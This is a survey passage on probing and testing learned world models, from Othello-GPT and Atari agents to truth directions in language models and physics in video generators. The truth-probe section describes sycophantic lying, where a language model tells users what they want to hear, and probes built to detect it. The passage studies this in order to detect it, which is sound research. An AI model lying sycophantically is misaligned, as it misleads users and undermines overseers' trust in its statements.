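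A high score on new frames shows that the code contains information about speed, but a powerful probe, rather than the encoder, might have extracted it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and compared probes' accuracy on these labels with their accuracy on a real task, naming each word's part of speech. On one language model's codes, a linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% on the real task. On the random labels, the linear probe reached about 71% and the network about 93%. The network's success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the code than the linear probe's.

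Neither score shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers edit the code. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by Δ is

z′ = z + Δ w / ‖w‖²

Suppose we edit the code so that the speed reading rises by 10 km/h. If the model then predicts that the car will be further along the road, by about the right distance, it is using this direction in the code as speed. The edit needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the prediction. Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model builds on probing, call such interventions "an important validity check".

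### The board inside Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues had used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), on a small language model that became known as Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal.

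For each of the 64 squares, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so their accuracy on the trained network wasn't due to the probes alone.

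The researchers then changed the model's internal state until the probe's reading of one square changed, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is good evidence that the model used its internal board to choose moves.

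The linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes were almost perfect when they classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. This suits a model that predicts both players' moves in turn, because it can then use the same rule for both. A failed probe can mean that a concept is present in a form the researchers didn't expect.

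The later blog post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), by Jennifer Lin, Adam Karvonen and colleagues, examined how the model computes its board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small area, such as one that updates a few squares in a row when a disc lands at one end and certain neighbours are occupied. They did not find a single procedure for trapping discs that the model applies everywhere. The internal board can therefore be correct almost all the time even though the model may never have learned the general rule behind it. (Studies of taxi routes and planetary orbits have since pointed the same way.)

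How much a model relies on such an internal state also depends on its training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) repeated the probes and edits with transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. The cube's state was easier to read from the codes of models that had first been trained explicitly to predict it. Replacing the encoded state with a different one was also more likely to make these models choose a good move for the new state.

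### Probing the models that agents learn in

Othello-GPT is not an agent's world model, and its input is already symbolic. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied the same methods to two world models that learned Atari games from pixels. IRIS turns each picture into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next picture by gradually removing noise. The table gives the R² of linear probes for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

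| Probe trained on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a linear probe can predict both from the raw pixels. By the definition of Li and colleagues, these results don't show that the models learned anything. The results for the ball are better evidence, since the pixel probe failed on it. In IRIS, most of the information about the ball was already in the code for a single frame. A probe predicted the ball's horizontal position from that code with an R² of 0.83, before the transformer processed it.

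Zhang also pushed IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses these directions to represent positions, because Zhang didn't compare them with random directions or check whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. Their recurrent model has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts how two discs move and collide. They edited the hidden state once, to represent a change in one disc's velocity, and then let the model run for 12 steps without further correction. To pass, an edit had to produce motion that matched a simulation of the altered disc, leave quantities that the change should not affect as they were, and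 have different results from random and wrongly aimed edits. Velocity edits confined to four directions in the hidden state passed, but position edits failed the controls. This model had an easier task than IRIS, because it received positions and velocities as numbers and had trained on examples of altered motion.

### Readable codes with wrong consequences

A planner relies on predictions of what would happen under each action, and a probe of the current code can't test those predictions. Vakalis (2026) tested them in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* by starting a simulator and a world model from the same state and giving both the same alternative actions. After five steps, a probe read the quantity that mattered for the task, such as a simulated cheetah's running speed. Vakalis first checked that the probe could read this quantity from real frames and detect the real effects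 of the actions. In the table, an R² below zero for the imagined effects means that a model did worse than predicting that the actions have no effect.

| Task and model | Current value | Real effects | Imagined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Spinning finger, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

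On the cheetah, LeWorldModel's predicted code as a whole moved in nearly the right direction after an action. But the small part of that movement that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real change and about twice as large. An overall measure of prediction error would have missed this. PreJEPA, which predicts the codes of a frozen image encoder, did not fail as severely and mostly underestimated the effects of actions. The cheetah results rest on a weak measurement, because even with real outcomes the probe explained at most a fifth of the variation for LeWorldModel.

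The result can also depend on which part of a model researchers probe. In DreamerV3, Vakalis could read the queried quantity only from the encoder's probability distribution over codes. The same probes failed on the code sampled from that distribution and on the recurrent state, even when the two were combined, although Dreamer's actor receives both as input.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a similar gap between what the codes contain and how agents succeed. In DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, their probes recovered positions well but speeds less accurately, especially when the models had learned from pixels. They then removed the networks that TD-MPC2 uses to estimate reward and value and to choose actions, and planned with its forecasts alone. Reward fell sharply on the two pixel tasks where the forecasts were worst, so the removed networks had been compensating for a poor model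 of the world.

A code can contain the information a planner needs but arrange it badly for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task. The versions' probe scores differed by at most 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. If the code exaggerates small differences in the block's angle and shrinks large differences in its position, a planner that judges plans by how close they get to the goal's code will choose the wrong one, even though a probe can read both quantities exactly.

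Wang and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of random plans by distances in the code matched the ranking by their real results. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the original model. When they also trained the code to encode which action had led from one frame to the next, the correlation rose to 0.42 and the success rate to 64%. They also trained the best version to predict the demonstrator's action from the current code and the goal's code. Its success rate was 93%, but its rank correlation was 0.41, so better ranking of random plans explains only part of the gain.

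### When concepts appear in new combinations

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches more broadly. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each code as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several methods of this type to three driving models, including their own method, which uses small groups of directions. Some of the directions or groups they found, called features, responded strongly to cars and traffic lights. Editing selected features prevented collisions in two simulated scenes that the researchers had picked out, which shows that such edits can work but not how reliably.

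Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. The problem arises under superposition, when a code represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept still adds its own vector to the code, but the vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

A code of two numbers can represent three concepts, such as skidding, rain and night, as arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart. The code for a situation is the sum of the arrows that apply. If we train a probe to detect skidding on just two situations, skidding in the rain by day and driving in the rain at night without skidding, it can separate them perfectly with a line halfway between their codes. But the code for skidding on a dry road at night is equally far from both, so it falls exactly on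 the line and the probe can't classify it. The information is still in the code, because if no arrow can point backwards, the smallest set of arrows that adds up to it is skidding and night.

The same limit applies to large codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a method that searches for the smallest set of vectors needs a code of about 920 numbers. A linear probe would need about 20,000, but a typical language model has around 4,000.

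In simulations, the search was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations when given the true arrows. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% using arrows learned from data, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes, mainly because many of their arrows pointed in the wrong directions. With 10,000 concepts, the search couldn't learn good arrows either.

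The simulations assume that concepts combine by addition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real language models, where the search classified texts with 95.8% accuracy, slightly above linear probes (95.6%) and sparse autoencoders (94.6%). But these tests contained no new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations in ordinary text.

### The skull that only looks symmetric

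The failures above are partly failures of measurement, since a probe can miss a concept that is in the code. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic possibility that training often produces badly formed concepts, which it calls the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, for example by using separate machinery to count bricks and to count apples. It is entangled if ideas that should be independent interfere, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

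Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each internal unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same architecture, but they trained it by ordinary gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

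The copy's output looked identical, but the network worked differently inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the internal pictures were irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

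One objection is that the copy might contain the same features in a rotated form, as the best codes do in the theorem about LeJEPA. But Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they combined the units in other ways and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. A bigger concern is that the example may not generalise far, because the copy learned only one picture and nothing in its training rewarded it for being able to draw a second skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and do not claim that gradient descent always has this effect. Their evidence from large models is anecdotal. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time for chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models.

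But there is also direct evidence, though only from artificial sequences, that prediction can produce well-separated concepts when the world itself consists of separate parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by several independent hidden parts. The networks learned a separate representation for each part, even when they had enough room to represent every combination jointly.

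The form of compression may matter too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of Kumar's co-authors, trained an autoencoder to compress a network's internal activity. They rewarded the network for making that activity easy to compress as well as for doing its task. A network that learned to draw a butterfly with this extra reward had much more regular internal patterns. They also trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the median transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as without it. This favours the idea that compression encourages general concepts, but the reward applied to the network's own activity. An ordinary encoder only has to make its output small, and the steps that produce that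 output can be as untidy as they were for the copied skull.

### Do separately trained models agree?

If different models keep learning the same code, that code might reflect the world rather than the quirks of one network. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

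The measure uses about 1,000 pictures, each paired with a text. For each pair, it uses a vision model to find the ten other pictures most similar to the picture, and a language model to find the ten other texts most similar to the text. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose paired texts are among the ten texts. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on another measure of similarity. Some of the agreement between language models therefore comes from their shared architecture. Architecture doesn't explain agreement between vision and language models as well, since an untrained text encoder scored no better than chance in that comparison (described below). *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst,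 Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that newer and more capable language models still align better with vision models, provided that the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models agreed much less with each other than two vision models or two language models did.

Models may also agree in how they use their codes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligned these directions between language and vision models. Rotating a direction from a text-only model and adding it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of a picture changed which object the model named there. This is better evidence than similarity scores because it tests a specific prediction by intervening on the model.

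### A theorem about agreement

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun showed in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under certain conditions, any number of JEPAs trained separately on different types of data will learn the same code up to a rotation. Their JEPAs learn by giving similar codes to paired inputs, such as two captions. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that every picture or text fully determines the state behind it. The pairs must also link the same states, equally often, in each type of data, and the best code for these pairs must be unique up to a rotation.

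If each picture and each text determines the state, we can prove the theorem by rewriting both training problems in terms of states. They are then the same problem, so they have the same solution. The theorem covers only perfectly trained encoders, and it doesn't cover models with a learned predictor that takes actions into account, which an agent's world model needs.

The theorem suggests pairing different descriptions of the same scene. Two fragments of one caption share its wording as well as its subject, so an encoder may use part of its code to represent wording, which has no counterpart in a picture. Balestriero and LeCun tested this on 29,000 photographs with five captions each. They trained one image encoder only on images and several text encoders only on text.

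| Text encoder trained on | Shared neighbours | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one picture | 0.062 | 4.4% |
| Fragments of one caption | 0.047 | 2.7% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.042 | 2.1% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.010 | 0.1% |

The effect grew with more data. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, scored 0.184 against a standard vision model. The best language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with about 660 times as many parameters. Training on different descriptions needed 42 times fewer samples to match next-word prediction on the same collection of texts. But even at 0.184, fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched, so the two models' codes are far from being the same up to a rotation.

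Xin Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, pointed out a gap between the theorem and this recipe. Suppose there are four scenes and each pair consists of two views of the same scene. A one-number code could separate scenes 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, or scenes 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Both codes are perfect solutions because they give paired views identical values, but they are uncorrelated and no rotation turns one into the other, so the uniqueness assumption fails. With 60 scenes and eight-number codes, the perfect codes form a 436-dimensional family, and rotation accounts for only 28 of those dimensions.

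This problem doesn't arise if some pairs link different but related scenes, which the theorem's formal statement allows. Real captions don't meet another of the theorem's assumptions, because they describe only part of a picture. Li accepts that the experiments still show which pairs produce better agreement. The theorem explains why good pairs might help, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental result.

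Even perfect agreement between encoders wouldn't establish truth, since it can come from a shared blind spot, a shared architecture or a biased set of pictures. In the world2vec experiments, LeWorldModel's encoders agreed almost exactly across runs but forecast poorly. Agreement can also exclude true information. Balestriero and LeCun treat the camera's position as a nuisance because no caption determines it, but they note that an agent acting through the camera has to track it.

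### What is predictable and what is true

The difference between compressing data well and representing the truth is easier to see in language models, because their data contain false statements. Suppose that 70% of the texts on some question repeat a myth and 30% correct it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 70% compresses these texts better than one that gives the myth 10% and the correct answer 90%. The first model needs an average of 0.88 bits per text to encode the answer, and the second needs 2.37.

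The model might still represent which answer is correct, if that helps it predict different kinds of text. Researchers want to find such a representation without labels, because labels aren't available for questions that people can't answer. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

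The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes (x⁺) and one answering no (x⁻), and takes the model's internal state for each. It first rescales the two groups separately, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes" or "no". It then trains a linear probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1 to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part of the loss requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so other information is needed to determine which output means true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

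However, many things besides truth are consistent under negation. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can minimise this loss. For example, a probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by outputting 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ on every question about France, and the reverse on all the others. Their experiments showed that the method finds a prominent feature of this kind, which may not be truth. When they added one of two random words to the end of each prompt, the probe often detected the word instead of the answer. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it often detected her opinion.

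In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark instead used simple statements labeled true or false, such as which country a city is in. They took the difference between a model's average internal state for the true statements and for the false ones. This direction also separated true statements from false ones on other topics. Adding it while the model processed a false statement made the model more likely to label the statement true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They also tested whether the direction merely tracked how probable the text was. In some sets of negated statements, the true ones were less probable than the false ones, and probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did poorly on those sets.

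### How far truth probes transfer

If such a direction represents truth in general, it should work on material unlike its training data. Tests of this from 2025 and 2026 have given mixed results. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used a probe that can also classify a statement as neither true nor false, and the probe transferred well between statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on the exam questions in MMLU, a standard benchmark, than probes trained on those questions. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes often failed when the new task was very different. Probes trained on separate tasks had dissimilar directions and used few of the same features.

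Some of the disagreement may come from which layers researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on plain factual statements at every layer of a model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost every true statement as false and almost every false one as true. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements.

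*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another form of lying, in which the usual expectations are reversed, ranked a true statement above a false one only about 28% of the time on the five original types, where guessing would give 50%. But a single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So the model has both directions that work across many types of truth and narrower ones, and a probe trained on one type may find a narrow one.

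Compression doesn't seem to be the only cause of these divisions. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other types in base models, which had only learned to predict text, than in the chat models that developers trained from them.

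## Tests of how far the models generalise

Probes and edits show what a latent code contains in the situations researchers give the model. A model that has learned a real rule should also be right in situations its training never covered, and researchers test this at three levels of difficulty. In the driving game, the easiest test is a new track with the same kinds of bends and speeds as the training tracks. A harder test combines familiar elements in a new way, such as a wet road at night after training on wet roads by day and dry roads at night. The hardest goes outside the training range, for example with a car going twice as fast as any in the recordings. A model can pass the easiest test by relying on resemblance to past cases, but this is much less reliable in the hardest.

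### Rolling and colliding balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran all three tests on simulated videos, for which they could calculate the right answer. The first videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. A frozen autoencoder compressed each video. A second network, trained from scratch, generated the rest of the compressed video from its first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving. They then compared the balls' velocities in the generated videos with the true ones.

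On new videos from the training range, the networks were almost perfect. For the rolling ball, the average error was 0.022 for a small network trained on 30,000 videos and 0.012 for a large one trained on 3 million. Even a flawless video would have an error of 0.010, because measuring positions from pixels is slightly imprecise. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the large network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high.

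Using more videos or a larger network did not fix this. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Increasing the network from 310 million to 456 million parameters brought no improvement.

Kang and colleagues checked that the autoencoder reproduced these events accurately, so the fault probably lies in what the second network learned about motion. An ideal compressor of the kind Solomonoff described would favour "keep the same velocity", a very short rule that holds at every speed. The trained network learned something else that fits the training range about as well.

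### Matching the nearest case

Kang and colleagues left gaps in the training data to find out what the network had learned. In one experiment, every ball rolled either slowly (1.0 to 1.25) or fast (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to drift towards one of the trained speeds, which breaks the law of inertia. When the gap was narrower, the network usually generated the correct speed. Similarly, in collisions, errors were small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for combinations outside them.

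In another experiment, the network trained only on fast balls moving to the right. When it was given a slow ball, it made the ball speed up. The researchers then added mirror images of the training videos, so that some balls moved to the left. After this change, the network occasionally made a slow ball moving to the right turn round, apparently because it had matched the ball to a mirrored video.

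Kang and colleagues also tested which features matter most in this matching. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the network kept the object's colour and changed its shape straight after those frames, so a blue ball became a blue square. A network trained on small red balls and large blue ones kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Comparing the features in pairs gave a consistent order of importance, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape.

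Every object in the training videos kept its shape throughout, but the network did not learn that objects generally do so. In this test, it instead followed the pattern that blue things are square, which was equally true of the training data. A model can therefore learn a coincidence rather than a concept that fits all of its training data just as well.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The networks did much better on the second kind of test, for which Kang and colleagues used a simulator where balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing, trained on up to 60, and asked people to judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

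| Network | Combinations in training | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Large | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Large | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Medium | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each combination had 100,000 videos, so adding combinations increased both the amount of data and its variety. But performance on familiar combinations was already good with six combinations, which suggests that most of the improvement came from variety. The smallest set included every pair of object types, so the network had been trained on every two-way interaction, but it still failed on two thirds of the new scenes.

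Even in small experiments, networks generalised to some new combinations. After training on videos in which either a square or a ball moved while the other stood still, a network could correctly generate both moving at once. This is probably the most useful kind of generalisation for an agent, since most new situations consist of familiar parts. But when a ball was within about a pixel of fitting through a gap, the network often generated the wrong outcome, and more data won't fix this because the image doesn't show whether the ball will pass.

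### Larger video models

Kang and colleagues' networks trained only on coloured shapes, whereas the best-known video generators learn from huge collections of real footage. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. It reports that pretrained video models learned to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees, even though they were trained only to predict pixels. Two models trained from scratch on the same task fitted its data more closely, but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

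The general models still have trouble with longer chains of events. According to *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally scored lower when several laws applied in turn, because the position and speed at the end of one stage have to carry over to the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. *Physion-Eval* (2026) found generated videos convincing for sunsets and flames but poor at collisions and irreversible changes, such as dropped plates that stayed whole. Hu's encoders similarly mixed up tipped cups with upright ones.

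### A map of Manhattan

Sequence models allow a sharper test, because researchers can write down the whole of a small world and compare it with what the model learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the street network of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, turned them into lists of directions such as "east, north, north", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, and the transformers usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal states also appeared to encode the current location.

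But a model can predict legal moves without tracking anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full, although it has no information about the board. They therefore proposed two stricter tests:

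- Compression: two routes that end at the same intersection must allow exactly the same continuations.
- Distinction: two routes that end at different intersections must differ in some continuation, even if the difference appears only several turns later.

The transformers did poorly on these tests. The street map reconstructed from their predicted routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

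Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, which forced the transformer to find its way from places it had not planned to pass through. Its map was too faulty for it to find another route reliably, and its performance fell sharply. Keyon Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

The experiment also found incoherent world models in Othello and logic puzzles, which complicates the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT. The local rules behind that model's internal board can be right for almost every position and still fail when a test includes positions they don't cover.

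### Orbits without gravity

A year later, some of the same researchers asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned why they move as they do. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were accurate, including for solar systems that were not in the training data.

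They then tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe, which trains the network a little further on a small data set for a new task and examines how it answers the cases that the data set leaves out. A linear probe would instead look at the internal code. If the network has learned the state of the world (here the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses), it should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and usually different answers to inputs with different states.

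In the most direct version of this test, the researchers trained the transformer on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of outputs, to find the law that the predicted forces followed. The resulting formulas did not resemble Newton's, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

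In the Othello version of the test, networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently, as one would expect if the networks kept only what they needed for the next prediction. This tendency also hurt later learning, since networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the full board.

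One can object that the orbit task did not require gravity. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse from past positions without computing a force. Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions in much this way decades before Newton explained them. On this reading, the transformer learned a good compression of the data, but not the law of gravity, which physicists value because it also applies to other problems.

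*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to emerge even with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens. Its subtitle indicates that it looks for the answer in the network's inductive biases. If those biases are the cause, the orbit result is evidence against the hope that accurate prediction alone will produce the right concepts, but not against transformers in general.

### Training a sequence model to keep a state

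An ordinary transformer can look back over the entire sequence whenever it makes a prediction. It therefore has no need to compress the past into a single state, and two routes to one intersection can leave it with quite different internal codes. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose adding a second task to remedy this. From the hidden state hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, a predictor has to forecast the next hidden state:

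ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The forecast must match the transformer's actual next state, and the model must also predict tokens from the forecast. In the taxi example, the forecast after "turn north" can be right only if hₜ already contains the current location, because f has no access to the earlier turns. The added task closely resembles a JEPA's, and predicting real tokens prevents the codes from collapsing.

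Teoh and colleagues report significant gains over ordinary next-token training on tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language, along with more compact codes. The method directly addresses the incoherence of the taxi maps. Whether it would recover gravity is less clear, because the shape of a planet's elliptical orbit and the planet's position on it already form a compact state with a simple rule for the next step. Requiring codes to be consistent over time doesn't determine which of several consistent descriptions a network will learn.

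### Agents in new levels and mazes

Researchers usually trained and scored early world-model agents on the same games, so the scores revealed little about generalisation. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand et al., 2021) trained an agent based on MuZero on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, and tested it on levels it had not played. Planning, a wider variety of training levels and extra losses that trained the model to predict its observations or latent codes all improved the results. The same measures didn't always help on Meta-World, where a robot arm has to carry out new tasks. Unlike a new level of a familiar game, a new task can require information that the old tasks never required the code to keep.

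A more recent experiment changed the physics, the layout and the appearance of the world separately. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, trained JEPA world models on recordings without rewards and used them to plan towards a picture of a goal. They tested each model frozen, as is usual, and also with a procedure that corrects it while it is in use:

1. The agent plans with the current model and carries out the first few actions.
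2. It compares the code that the model predicted with the code of what the camera then recorded.
3. One step of ordinary training reduces the difference, changing only a few layers of the network.
4. The agent plans again with the corrected model.

The corrections use no rewards or demonstrations, and each episode starts again from the original model. The table shows how often an agent reached its goal in a maze. The corrections in the last two columns change different parts of the predictor, and both also change the end of the encoder.

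| Test condition | Frozen | Last predictor block corrected | First predictor block corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze and physics | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| A fifth of the mass | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| 20 times the damping | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Unseen mazes | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

Changed physics did little harm even to the frozen model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can infer the new physics from its three most recent input frames. The differences in the first three rows are mostly smaller than the spread between test runs, so the table doesn't show that correction helps there. Correction clearly helped in unseen mazes, but those figures come from a separate model trained on 25 other mazes, so they can't be compared directly with the rows above.

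Changes of shape had a larger effect. In a block-pushing task, the model trained on four shapes, and its success rate dropped substantially on three new ones. Correction nearly doubled the success rate on the new shapes. But it also raised the rate on the training shapes by more than 20 percentage points, so much of the frozen model's error did not come from unfamiliar conditions.

Correction clearly helped when the researchers blurred the pictures, darkened them or added noise. It helped much less when they painted the movable block or the fixed target shape red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart. A decoder trained to visualise the codes often drew an unseen red block in the grey of the training data, and an unseen shape as a similar familiar one. This looks like the matching that Kang and colleagues found in video models, but it occurs here in a model that agents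 use to act.

The model may also learn less from correction during planning than the improved scores suggest. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) compares this correction with a much cruder method that adds the same vector to every prediction. Within a single episode, the correction mainly removes a constant offset, as the cruder method does. Errors that depend on the action take many episodes to correct, and they matter most when an agent chooses between actions.

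### Why planners find a model's mistakes

An accurate model can still produce bad plans under familiar conditions. A planner searches through many possible plans, including atypical ones, for the one with the best predicted result. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates its result.

Suppose a planner compares 300 plans and the model predicts 299 of them perfectly. The best of these would leave the car 2 metres from its goal. The remaining plan would leave it 50 metres away, but the model predicts that it would end at the goal. The average error is only about 17 centimetres, yet the planner will choose the one plan that the model got wrong. If the model had instead made that plan look even worse than it was, the error would have done no harm.

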